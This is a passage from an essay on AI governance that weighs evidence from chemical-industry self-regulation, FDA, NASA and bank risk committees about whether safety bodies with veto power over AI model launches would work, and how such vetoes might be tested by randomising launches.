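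Companies chose whether to join the association, and one with a bad record had more to gain from a reputation for responsibility. Lenox calls this adverse selection in his later paper. Because of it, members' slow progress doesn't show that the code made them pollute more. Lenox also discusses free riding, where a company benefits from the industry's better image but leaves the work of improving it to others. Either would produce slow progress among members, but only free riding would mean that the code was failing to change behaviour. Adjusting for plant size and products doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

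King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain "without explicit sanctions". This is plausible, and the inspections in California support it with evidence from a case where rules were enforced. But King and Lenox didn't study any companies that followed the same code with penalties, so they couldn't test whether penalties would have fixed the problem.

The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which might have provided that test. But certification isn't quite a penalty, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without confirming that the pollution has fallen. Pollution was also already declining across the industry, so any before-and-after comparison would have to account for that. The same caution applies to the outside auditors that AI companies have promised, since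 an auditor can confirm that a safety committee exists and meets without learning much about whether it could stop a launch.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Each of these cases bears on only one or two of the six conditions for a forceful veto.

| Case | Condition it bears on | Closest arrangement in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committees | Hearing about danger in time | Transluce's unredacted reports to OpenAI's safety committee |
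| FDA advisory committees | Needing the body's approval, which these committees lack | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| NASA's technical authority | Needing approval; independence from those who want to launch | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, though he is an employee |
| Bank risk committees and officers | Independence and standing, without a power to refuse | The board committees in the White House Accord |
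| Inspections in California | Detecting and punishing breaches | The European Commission's power to test models |
| Responsible Care | What happens when nobody detects or punishes breaches | Developers' voluntary promises |

None of them tests whether executives' power to remove the people who refuse makes a difference, and only the monitoring committees and the Columbia report provide much evidence about people's willingness to object.

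The small number of AI developers would make an experiment like California's very difficult. If a regulator gave strong vetoes to two of the five main American developers, chosen at random, there would be only ten possible pairs. Even if the vetoes had no effect, the chosen two would turn out to be the most cautious of the five one time in ten. Researchers usually want the probability of such a chance result to be below one in twenty, so no result could be convincing by that standard, however large the effect.

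Choosing *launches* at random would work better. If the five companies released 50 models a year between them, a regulator could send 25 to an independent reviewer with the power to delay them and leave the other 25 to the usual process. The regulator would have to wait until companies had set their plans before telling them which launches it had picked, so that researchers could see what changed. But staff who know that half of all launches face a strict review would probably prepare every launch more carefully, and the comparison would miss part of the benefit, as it did in California.

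Harm from AI models is also harder to measure. Levine and colleagues could count injuries, and the banking researchers could look up share prices. A dangerous AI model may do no visible harm for years, or may help someone do harm that nobody traces back to it. It can also be hard to judge how serious a known fault is, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Researchers would probably have to measure changes to releases instead, but by that measure a reviewer who delays harmless models would look just as effective as one who delays dangerous ones.

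AI developers also move much faster. The FDA normally allows about ten months to review a standard new drug after accepting the application. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released its successor within seven weeks, so a committee that met once a quarter, the minimum for banks under Dodd-Frank, could have missed both decisions. A rule copied from banking would need to tie the committee's meetings to launches instead of the calendar. Frequent releases also help researchers, because a company that releases ten models a year gives outsiders ten chances to see whether its committee changes its plans, if it publishes what it had planned to do.
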